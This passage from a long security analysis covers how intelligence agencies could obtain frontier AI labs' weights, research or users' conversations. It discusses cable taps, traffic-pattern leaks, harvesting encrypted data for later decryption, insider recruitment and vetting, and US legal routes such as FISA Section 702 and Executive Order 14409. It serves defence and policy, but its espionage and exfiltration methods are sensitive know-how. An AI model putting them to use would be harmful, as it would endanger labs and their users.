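An agency that controls a machine at one end of a connection can read the data despite the encryption, because the data has to be decrypted there. That machine may not belong to the lab. Many online services let another company handle incoming connections, and that company decrypts the traffic before passing it on. An agency looking for a modern equivalent of the point where Google removed encryption, which an NSA slide marked with a smiley face, would start with these companies.

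A tap is also useful to an agency that already has an implant. If the lab copied its weights to another site, the tap would collect the terabyte of encrypted data, and the implant would only have to send out the connection's key. The lab's cap on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this, because the lab would have approved the transfer itself and the key would be small enough to fit under the cap.

There is a precedent for breaking the cryptography. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian and colleagues showed that many servers used the same few 1,024-bit prime numbers for key exchange. A state could do one very large calculation for a prime and then decrypt individual connections with little further computation. They estimated that breaking two primes would expose 18 percent of the top million secure websites and 66 percent of virtual private network (VPN) servers, and thought the leaked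 documents were consistent with the NSA having done something like this. That was an inference, but an agency has good reason to invest in breaking cryptography that many servers share.

### What a tap still shows

Even when traffic is encrypted, an agency can see the addresses at each end, the time and the amount of data. If it saw a two-terabyte transfer between a lab's training site and a cloud partner shortly before a product launch, it could guess roughly how large the new model is.

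Patterns in the traffic can sometimes reveal content too. Chatbots often send an answer a few words at a time, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or trained software to recognise from those patterns whether a conversation was about a chosen topic. It worked very well on most of the 28 models tested. In a simulation with one target conversation in 10,000, it often produced no false alarms but missed most of the targets. Several providers responded by adding random padding to their answers.

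A lab can hide these patterns on its own links by sending dummy data so that the flow looks constant. This wastes capacity, but a lab with dedicated fibre can spare it more easily than a service that answers millions of customers.

The table applies this to the main kinds of traffic a lab sends. Its entries are inferences from how such systems work, assuming the lab encrypts its links competently.

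| Traffic | When an agency could read it | What a tap shows anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Weights copied between sites or to a cloud partner | With the key, or by breaking the encryption | The time, the destination and the model's approximate size |
| Training spread over several data centres | On the same terms, after working out the format | When a run starts or stalls, and which sites take part |
| Staff working remotely | With control of the laptop or the lab's VPN server, or by breaking the encryption | Who connects, from where and at what hours |
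| Customers' questions and answers | Wherever a server decrypts them, or by breaking the encryption | Which networks use the service and how heavily, and sometimes the topic |

A lab can also encrypt the weights file before sending it, so an agency that broke the connection's encryption would get a file that was still encrypted. This only helps if the file's key does not travel over the same connection or another one that the agency records.

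Training over several sites is harder to protect in practice because the sites continuously exchange model updates at very high speed, so the lab needs encryption hardware that can keep up. A lab might be tempted to leave a private link unencrypted, as Google and Yahoo did.

### Recording now and reading later

An agency can also store encrypted traffic until it finds a way to read it, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The expected way is a large quantum computer, which could solve the mathematical problems behind today's key exchanges. Forward secrecy doesn't prevent this, because the recording already contains everything needed to calculate the key once somebody can solve those problems.

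CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes this as a strategy of intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere. Leaked NSA rules from 2009, which the Guardian published, let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking.

Storage costs limit what an agency can collect from a lab. If a lab's public service produced a million tokens a second, a year of its answers would come to about 126 terabytes, plus perhaps several times as much in packet overhead. Any large agency could store that. A training link that carries one terabit a second would produce 126 terabytes in about 17 minutes and about four exabytes (four million terabytes) in a year, so the agency would have to choose which parts to keep. A copy of the weights is small by comparison, but it would pass in 80 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, so the agency would have to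 be recording at the right moment.

A frontier model that an agency cannot decrypt until 2032 will probably be of little use by then, but a politician's or weapons scientist's conversations with a chatbot may still be interesting. Harvesting encrypted traffic is therefore much more useful for spying on a lab's customers than for stealing its models, unless the wait turns out to be short.

### The warning of December 2026

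On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA sounded more urgent in a separate release that day. It called the discoveries a significant threat, alongside quantum computing, and told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

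None of the agencies said which cryptography had been weakened. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, but a US official said the warning concerned a different discovery (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Anthropic says its attack beats existing methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses (quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

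In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred that the weakened systems were 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most key exchanges that aren't yet post-quantum. Valsorda noticed that the NSA told operators to look for these curves but accepted larger ones and RSA, an older system, as stopgaps. The inference is weaker because, as Matishak and Martin point out, none of the listed algorithms was approved for those networks anyway, and the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken.

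Later evidence supports Valsorda. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced the next day that they were moving away from P-256, one of the main 256-bit curves. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings didn't affect the post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, had reported that experts saw no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption. That report is consistent with the joint statement, since a weakened system may still be very expensive to break.

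Mozilla's cryptographers did not know the details, but they assumed that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one widely used system. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* calls this an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. That threat applies to frontier labs, which are high-value targets, and the NSA is a well-resourced state agency.

The NSA also knows more than most about the weaknesses, because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it on what to publish and when. No one has publicly shown that the NSA can turn them into a working attack, or that it has tried.

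Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had the attack years ago. In 2015 the agency dropped P-256 from its approved list but kept the 384-bit curve, and it brought back RSA at a strength no greater than P-256's. It said that older systems would be in use for longer than it had planned. The NSA had already required the 384-bit curve for top secret information, so it may have dropped P-256 simply to have one standard. Wang also thinks the agency opposed "hybrid" key exchange, which combines old and new algorithms so that an attacker has to break both, because it knew the old part was worthless. Valsorda draws the opposite conclusion from the NSA's decision to accept hybrids in December, and thinks its earlier objection was probably about simplicity. Wang's theory is possible, but there is little evidence for it.

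### How far the migration has got

According to Mozilla, 52 percent of the secure connections Firefox starts use post-quantum key exchange, and many of the others don't because the website hasn't switched it on. A lab that controls both ends of a link can switch sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved the deadlines for their own migrations from several years out to the first half of 2027, with earlier deadlines for critical systems. This implies that some of their systems still relied on the older algorithms in December 2026.

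Other deadlines are later. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and Google aims to switch by 2029 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Otto puts the deadline for the whole US federal transition at 2030, but Matishak and Martin put it at 2035, with 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures on the most important systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, wants large organisations to finish by 2035 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

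Upgrading the key exchange protects only future traffic. If an agency recorded a lab's connections in 2025 and can break the key exchange they used, it can read those recordings whatever the lab does in 2027.

Digital signatures are different because a forged signature is useful only while systems still accept the old algorithm, which for hardware could be a long time. The NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust are especially hard to update. An agency that could break the maker's signature algorithm could sign its own firmware without stealing the maker's key, and even a server that accepts only signed updates would install it.

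### Whether a tap is enough

Cable access alone could give an agency a copy of the weights only if the lab sent them over a link the agency could read. In 2013, the agency might only have needed to find the right fibre. Now it would need a careless lab or a workable attack on the key exchange, and such an attack is less implausible than it was before December 2026. A lab that uses hybrid key exchange on every link and encrypts the files separately should be safe from a tap unless the agency also gets the keys.

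A tap is better suited to long-term monitoring of a lab than to stealing from it. It would show when a large training run begins, which partners receive a new model and which employees log in when something breaks at night, but almost nothing about how the model works. An agency that wanted users' conversations would learn some of their topics and collect encrypted traffic that it might be able to read one day.

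Tampering with a model through a cable is the least likely of the three, because encrypted connections normally detect any change to the data. An agency could delay or cut the traffic, but the lab would notice. The leaks also describe QUANTUM, a set of NSA techniques that infect a target's computer by inserting false replies into its web traffic. Encrypted websites now block most of these attacks, though an agency that could forge a site's credentials might still succeed. It would then have to get from the infected employee's laptop to the model.

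A tap on these links is more valuable to an agency that already has another way into the lab. The agency can use the tap to identify which administrators to approach, and to collect a huge encrypted file while a small implant or a cooperative insider supplies the key.

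## Could an agency get in through people who work in or near a lab?

An intelligence agency could probably learn much of a lab's research from the people who work there, and the lab's own government would need to deceive them less than a foreign one would. Using a person to copy the model weights would be harder, because a careful lab gives few employees access to them and requires two people to approve each access. The leaks show that GCHQ had a team for recruiting agents in the telecommunications industry, and that some NSA staff dealt with companies under cover. No public evidence shows either agency doing the same at an AI lab.

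### What the agencies did in the telecoms industry

In September 2013 the Guardian reported how the NSA and GCHQ got round encryption. The article, *Revealed* (Ball, Borger and Greenwald, 2013), described a GCHQ unit called the Humint Operations Team. "Humint" is short for human intelligence, or information from people. According to an internal document, the team was "responsible for identifying, recruiting and running covert agents in the global telecommunications industry", and it helped GCHQ with some of its most challenging targets. The published extract is good evidence that GCHQ gave a team this job, but it doesn't name an agent or a company, or show how many people the team recruited.

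The NSA evidence is older and vaguer. In October 2014 Maass and Poitras published a 2004 briefing on the agency's most closely guarded secrets. One line mentions "NSA personnel (under cover)" in connection with "specific commercial entities". The placeholder letters beside that phrase usually stood for American companies, but in one place they covered foreign ones too, and the NSA refused to clarify. Schneier (2014), in *NSA Has Undercover Operatives in Foreign Companies*, could not easily tell whether the operatives worked inside companies or only visited them. He saw no reason to think the agency had changed its behaviour since 2004.

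Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told Maass and Poitras that he would be surprised if the NSA had agents inside an American firm without at least one senior executive knowing. He thought political and legal problems made this unlikely, but he assumed that the NSA or CIA did it in foreign firms. His reasoning gives some reassurance about American labs but very little about a French one such as Mistral. Even at an American lab, an executive who knew might not tell the security team.

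In the best documented case, the employees didn't know they were helping. A SIM card holds a secret key that encrypts the radio link between a phone and its network. *Gemalto hacking shows that NSA and GCHQ are not shy about targeting* (Mok, 2015) recounts The Intercept's report of 19 February 2015 that British and American spies had hacked Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, in 2010 and 2011 and stolen keys. The spies began with the staff. Statewatch's *NSA-GCHQ* quotes The Intercept's description of GCHQ searching Gemalto employees' emails for people who might have access to the core networks and the systems that generated keys. The spies also got into the Facebook accounts of engineers at SIM makers and phone companies. According to Commsrisk, they used X-KEYSCORE, an NSA search system, to reach private emails on the companies' servers.

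GCHQ and Gemalto gave very different accounts of what the hack achieved. *UK, US agents hacked Gemalto to spy billions of mobiles* reports that GCHQ claimed on a slide to have Gemalto's entire network. Gemalto said it had noticed nothing until The Intercept called, and its first check found no sign of a breach, according to The Next Web (2015). About a week later it accepted that the agencies had probably attacked it, but said they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. IT Pro's *NSA & GCHQ SIM card hack* reports that Gemalto denied the hack had led to stolen keys.

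Both had reasons to slant their accounts, since the slide promoted an operation to colleagues and Gemalto had customers to reassure. It is also hard to work out in a week what intruders did four years earlier. Open Rights Group's *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance* (2020) reports that the agencies also tried the method on other SIM makers, without success at the time.

An agency that reads engineers' private messages can learn who runs which system, who is on holiday and who is unhappy at work, without recruiting anyone. A lab can monitor its own email, but it has little control over how well its staff protect their personal accounts.

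### Who is near a lab

RAND lists five ways of stealing weights through people. The first two are bribing or persuading an employee to help, and extorting one. The third is candidate placement, which means training someone to be a strong applicant for a sensitive job. Many companies hire on similar criteria, so a state can send someone it trained long before it chose the target. The fourth is organisational leverage, which means putting pressure on the company, for example through an investor who pushes it to adopt a partner's software. The fifth is organisationally approved access, where some or all of the company's leaders agree to the arrangement, often secretly.

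RAND thinks people without experience of recruiting insiders overestimate its difficulty because they assume a spy has to admit to being one. A spy can claim to be anybody. For example, a spy could pose as a campaigner who wants evidence to support a slowdown and approach a researcher who believes AI is moving too fast. If the researcher reports the approach, the report will point to the wrong culprit.

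The table matches these methods to the groups of people around a lab. The matches are inferences from what each group does, not findings about any particular company.

| Who | What they can often reach | Approaches that would suit them |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Accounts, machines and the logs that record misuse | Persuasion or extortion |
| Contractors | Support tools, buildings and test versions of models | Bribes, or a candidate placed with a little-known employer |
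| Cloud and chip suppliers | Rented servers, firmware and repair visits | Access approved by the supplier's managers without the lab's knowledge |
| Outside evaluators | Unreleased models and the staff who answer questions about them | Candidate placement or approved access |
| Investors and directors | Plans, budgets and senior managers | Organisational leverage |

Contractors are probably the easiest to approach. The data-labelling contractors who got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview had no agency behind them.

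A top agency will go to far more trouble. RAND cites a Yahoo News report on Stuxnet, the malware, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The people behind it set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz, and before that they attacked five vendors. An agency attacking an isolated network of the kind SL5 requires would also need somebody who could walk in.

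A government evaluator could also have a covert role. The NSA's Commercial Solutions Center publicly assessed companies' security products for government buyers, but Ball and colleagues found that the agency also used it to work with particular companies on putting vulnerabilities into products. Governments now test some AI models before release, and nothing suggests that those testers do anything similar. A lab can still limit the risk by letting testers query a model without giving them its weights or code.

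A government can also become an investor. The United States holds a 10 percent stake in Intel, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a government stake in his company, according to a NOTUS report that Gizmodo relayed. A stake would give the government another way to press for cooperation, though it wouldn't by itself let an agency read anything.

### Why a home government can be more honest

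An officer from the lab's own country often doesn't need a false identity and can appeal to patriotism, perhaps by explaining what Chinese spies are doing and asking for help. Contracts and secondments also bring engineers and officials together, so the request may come from someone the engineer already knows.

Security clearances, which a foreign service can't offer, give an employee access to government secrets and a legal duty to keep them. If an officer tells a cleared engineer that a conversation is classified, the engineer may not be free to report it to the lab. Maass and Poitras point out that telecoms and technology firms often have cleared employees, many of them former NSA, FBI or military staff, who deal openly with the agencies. This arrangement is legal and useful, since it lets companies receive classified warnings, but it also makes contact between a lab's staff and an agency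 look normal.

Home governments can also apply pressure. RAND gives the example of Sidd Bikkannavar, an American employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom US border officers detained on his return from Chile and pressured into letting them search his NASA phone. The case shows what a state can do to someone on its own soil, though it was not an intelligence operation against his employer. A foreign researcher who needs a visa has even more to lose by refusing. No agency is known to have used this kind of pressure against an AI lab employee.

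An agency that is honest about who it is also takes a risk, because the employee can go to the company's lawyers or to a newspaper. A 2009 GCHQ document that Ball and colleagues quote warned that leaks could damage "industry relationships". If companies stopped trusting GCHQ with their secrets, it would lose proprietary information that saved time in developing new capabilities. GCHQ apparently worried less about losing the public's trust, which it marked as a moderate risk. The risk of losing companies' trust also gives agencies that want the labs' help a reason not to recruit lab staff secretly.

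### The placements that are public

In the best known placement in 2026, about six Anthropic engineers are reportedly working inside the NSA. According to Gizmodo, their work included customising models for particular uses.

Engineers who spend months at the NSA could tell it a lot about how Anthropic works just by explaining why a tool behaves as it does. They would also leave with contacts there. But Anthropic reportedly sent them to help with its product, and it can choose people who know little about weight security or unreleased research. The company has also shown that it can refuse the government. The Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk because it declined to lift its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

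Former officials have joined labs at a higher level. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June and sat on its safety and security committee. A director in that position can see where the company's defences are weak. A lab would want him in that role because few people know more about how states break into networks.

The company chose the arrangement in both cases, and there is no evidence that an agency used either one to covertly obtain weights, research or users' conversations. The arrangements do make a later request easier, because the two sides already know each other.

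### What one person can carry out

A person can remember an idea but not a terabyte of weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight that fits into a few lines of pseudocode or a short verbal description is among the hardest to protect. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to memorise, but its designers could still describe the choices that made it work, and engineers elsewhere could then try to rebuild it.

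Several attacks on their list matter little for weights. They include elicitation (drawing information out of someone in what seems to be an ordinary conversation), reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. A former employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement and returned the laptop still remembers which experiments failed, and that knowledge can save a rival months.

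The study's twenty experts consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as their top concern. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses of this kind, including those created by former employees. Twenty is a small sample, and the scores are judgments rather than counts of actual thefts, but the ranking fits how easily one person can pass on an idea.

AI tools inside the lab may give one person access to more information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to the company's code can show users information they aren't supposed to see. A junior employee helping an agency might therefore be able to learn about other teams' projects by asking the assistant.

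### How far numbers and pairs protect the weights

The first defence is to give very few people access to the weights, and the second is to require two of them to approve each use. To see how these work together, suppose each person with access has the same small chance of agreeing to help a particular agency, independently of the others. A two-person rule means the agency needs two helpers instead of one.

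| People with access | At least one helper, if 1% would agree | At least two helpers, if 1% would agree | At least one helper, if 10% would agree | At least two helpers, if 10% would agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% | 99% | 97% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The percentages are invented for illustration. With ten people and a 1 percent chance each, the two-person rule greatly reduces the risk. With 500 people it makes almost no difference, because several of them are likely to be willing. Access to the weights can be limited to a group about the size of the one in the top row, but a lab's research methods may be known to a group closer in size to the one in the bottom row.

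The last two columns better fit a home government if patriotism and genuine government credentials make more people willing to help. The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which is doubtful if two colleagues served in the same agency or report to a manager who has already agreed.

An agency doesn't know who would agree to help, and each approach to the wrong person risks exposing the operation. It might therefore never find two helpers, even if they exist. The two would also have to be able to approve each other's requests. These obstacles are probably enough to stop a foreign service in most cases, provided that the lab really does keep the group with access small.

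### Watching staff

An insider-threat programme looks for employees who are misusing their access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' third level of security for insights includes spot checks, screening of new employees, strict procedures for people who leave, and software that flags unusual behaviour. The fourth level adds rules about reporting relationships. It also adds compulsory holidays, so that a stand-in might notice something odd, and "canary traps", pieces of false information that a lab plants to trace a leak.

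Some of these defences work less well against the lab's own government. A rule requiring employees to report relationships fails if an employee believes the law forbids the report. A canary trap works only if the false information turns up somewhere the lab can see it, so it won't catch an agency that keeps what it learns to itself. Behaviour monitoring holds up better because copying files at midnight looks the same whoever will receive them, but it can't detect what an employee says in a restaurant.

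The NSA's experience shows that such programmes are valuable and tend to arrive late. Snowden was a contractor, one of about 850,000 people in the United States with top-secret clearance. The agencies were supposed to limit which contractors learned of their work against encryption, but he saw it anyway. After his leaks, according to AI Frontiers, the NSA required two people to sign off on high-risk tasks, monitored staff for abnormal behaviour and ran independent audits. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, said the agency had to recognise that "trusted insiders could pose real threats".

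### Vetting by the government that might be spying

Government vetting should help a lab a good deal against foreign intelligence services. Investigators can examine criminal and financial records, interview friends and relatives, and sometimes use a polygraph. They may also know which universities or front companies a foreign service uses, while a lab's own recruiters probably don't.

Security vetting still misses spies. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen did enormous damage as a Russian spy in the FBI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for security-cleared staff only at their highest security level, and say the defence is imperfect even there.

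Government vetting does very little to stop the same government from getting in. Investigators look for foreign ties, debts and signs of disloyalty to the state. An engineer who would gladly help the NSA has none of these and would probably pass easily. If the agency wanted to place its own candidate, another branch of the same government would decide whether that person was trustworthy.

Vetting also produces a file on each employee's money troubles, relationships and past mistakes, the information a recruiter wants. In the United States a separate defence agency runs most background checks, so the NSA wouldn't automatically see a lab's files, but the government would hold them. Foreign services want them too. RAND cites the breach of the Office of Personnel Management, in which hackers based in China accessed tens of millions of clearance forms.

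A lab worried about both kinds of spy could use government vetting for its most sensitive jobs, run its own checks, and have its own investigators decide who gets access. Limiting what any one person knows would work better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments, separated by encryption at the fourth level, so that a planted employee can reach only one area. This works equally well whoever sent the employee. It also slows research, because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, and at the fifth level nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

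## What access can the Five Eyes governments get lawfully?

American agencies can buy access to most frontier models, test some of them before release, and probably compel a lab to hand over foreign users' conversations. No American law clearly lets them demand the weights. The Defense Production Act comes closest, but no court is known to have decided whether it allows this. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have broad hacking powers under their own laws, but little legal authority over a company in California.

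### What "access" can mean

In August 2026, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he didn't disclose whether any company had shown it an unreleased one. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government computing environment, or receiving a model for testing the security of classified networks.

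Government access to the weights depends on where the model runs. If the lab hosts it, the agency sends questions and gets answers, and the lab can monitor or close the account. If the model runs inside a government environment, the weights are on machines that the government or its cloud contractor maintains. Whether an official could copy them depends on who administers those machines and who holds the encryption keys, and the contracts aren't public.

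The parts of the NSA that lost access to Mythos 5 during the June 2026 export dispute were probably using a service that someone else could switch off. An agency with its own copy of the weights could have kept using the model, though it might have stopped anyway to comply with the government's order.

### Buying a model

Government agencies can buy what a lab sells. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached US federal customers in August 2026, a month after their public release, through a service that had passed FedRAMP, the US government's security review for cloud products. Executive Order 12333 of 1981 also lets US agencies contract with private companies for authorised intelligence purposes without revealing that they are the customer.

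On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which pushes the agencies to buy more AI. It directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also encourages them to use several suppliers, so that no single company can cut off their access.

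The memorandum could also let the NSA learn about the labs' defences. It directs the agency's AI Security Center and several departments to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing and technical support. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) summarises the purpose as guarding frontier models from foreign adversaries.

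A lab can attach conditions when it sells access to a model, as Anthropic did by restricting some military uses. The NSA has had exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. A contract therefore usually lets an agency use a model on terms the lab has accepted. It includes the weights only if the lab agrees to that too.

### Testing before release

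The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with the companies that make them. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements, which let the government receive major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and the two older agreements now have updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

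CAISI is a small civilian office. It has a few dozen technical staff and no permanent director, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, relaying Politico. Its agreements let its testers use a model and hear whatever the model's makers explain to them. The agreements don't give the NSA anything directly, though nothing public rules out CAISI sharing results with it. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

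On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the NSA a formal role. The agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

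The order attaches confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk" protections to that access, so its drafters evidently thought that an official might leak or misuse a model. It also rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or approval. The order doesn't specify whether "access" means a connection to the lab's servers or a copy of the model, and the protections would make sense for either.

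An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could now comply without delaying their releases. Thirty days is plenty of time to measure what a model can do, and to copy its files if the government ever holds them.

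On 4 August the White House reviewed its AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but had no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the process, that companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions, and that open-weight models appear to be exempt. Anyone can download an open-weight model after release, so the NSA needs no special arrangement to get those weights.

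The review might reveal more about research than about weights. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about how they built their models, what data they used and what their own testers found. Good answers would contain some of the algorithmic insights a spy would want. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in government systems would make those systems a target.

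### How voluntary is it?

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether the scheme is really voluntary. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications" because it creates classified tests and a review window that the government manages. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the NSA's label or see the test behind it. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

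The White House disagrees. One official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The same report cites two people familiar with the matter who said the government must approve the partners who get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

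The administration's behaviour supports the critics. In June it used export controls, which normally restrict what companies send abroad, to bar Anthropic from releasing its two newest models to any foreign national. Anthropic's frontier models were unavailable for 19 days, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June after weeks of negotiation. Also in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

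AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the early process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that labs probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. This seems the best reading of the evidence. No lab has to take part, but one that refuses knows that the Commerce Department can stop its sales.

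A lab will probably agree if an intelligence agency asks to test a model. That is weaker evidence about how it would respond to a request for its weights. Thirty days of testing is a small burden on a lab, but giving a government a copy of the weights would put the lab's most valuable asset somewhere the lab can't protect it. A CNN report carried by KEYT also found that companies were confused about which agency was in charge, which a lab might be able to use to delay a request it disliked.

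### Users' conversations

American agencies' legal powers are strongest for communications. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law behind PRISM, lets agencies require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of people the agencies believe are non-Americans abroad. A special court approves the general rules for this collection once a year, but not the individual targets.

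*FISA*, a CNN explainer (Grayer, 2026), lists phone companies, internet providers and email services among the companies the government can compel. The law's definition also covers companies that store or process the public's data, and Congress widened it in 2024 to include other services with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A chatbot company that keeps its users' conversations fits that definition well, though no public ruling confirms it. The orders are secret and companies can publish only rough ranges for how many they get, so outsiders can't tell how often the NSA has used section 702 to read chats.

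Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the court had approved new annual rules in March. Those rules last until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Providers still have to comply, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not caused a substantial drop in collection. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* adds that he wanted a quick renewal so that internet companies would not start refusing to comply.

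As of early December, Congress had not renewed it. The administration had asked for action by 9 December, and some senators wanted to attach renewal to the annual defence bill. The main obstacle is an old argument about whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected messages for information about Americans. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that favours a warrant, cites a count of more than 278,000 improper searches from a surveillance court opinion.

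Section 702 would be a poor way to spy on an American lab. Agencies can't use it to target anyone in the United States or any American anywhere, and American companies count as Americans. They also can't target a foreigner as a pretext for watching a particular person or company in the United States. But a lab's researchers write to colleagues abroad, and if one of those colleagues is a lawful target, the researchers' messages to that colleague end up in the same database as the colleague's.

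A foreign lab has much less protection. A French company's staff in Paris are non-Americans abroad, so if they use American email or cloud storage, the provider could have to hand over what they keep there. That might include the company's model weights if it stored them in an American cloud. The NSA would still need a foreign intelligence purpose that fits the court-approved rules, and interest in an ordinary commercial chatbot might not qualify.

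To get an American's conversations, the government needs a warrant or another court order aimed at that person. In a criminal case, the FBI can get a warrant for a user's chats, as it can for email. In a spying case, the FISA court can approve surveillance of an American if there is probable cause to think they are an agent of a foreign power.

### Could Washington demand the weights?

De Mooy argues that the government has no statutory authority to force companies to hand over models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. This Korean War-era law lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence.

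The argument that it covers weights starts from the broad definition of "materials", which includes products and the technical information needed to use them. If the Pentagon placed a priority order for a model, its lawyers could argue that the weights are the product. They could add that supplying a copy isn't new to labs, which already let cloud partners run their models on the partners' machines.

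The argument against using the Act to obtain weights is that it mostly decides which customers come first for things a company sells. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or one it makes only for its own use, unless the department directs otherwise. Closed labs sell their models' outputs and keep the weights to themselves. This argument seems stronger for a lab that has never delivered weights to anyone than for one that has already installed a model in a classified government cloud.

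Recent uses of the Defense Production Act don't settle whether the government can use it to make a company hand over model weights. In 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report on their largest training runs, including who held the weights and how they protected them. An agency would have learned a great deal from those reports about where the weights were, but the order didn't require anyone to deliver them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but labelled the company a supply-chain risk instead.

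Until March 2020, Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court for "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations, which could include a company's files. Congress let it expire, and the older rule that replaced it covers only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms.

A court could order a copy of the weights as evidence, for example in the trial of someone accused of stealing them. The government would then possess the weights lawfully but could not use them for intelligence, since courts normally limit what the parties can do with trade secrets. A president could also order the weights seized, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills without authority from Congress.

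The table sums up the American routes. The last column describes what each one yields without further agreement from the lab.

| Route | Who can use it | On whom | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase or contract | Any agency | Labs willing to sell | Use of a model |
| Testing agreements | CAISI | Labs that have signed | Use, before and after release |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA and other agencies | Labs that volunteer | Use for up to 30 days, and perhaps technical details |
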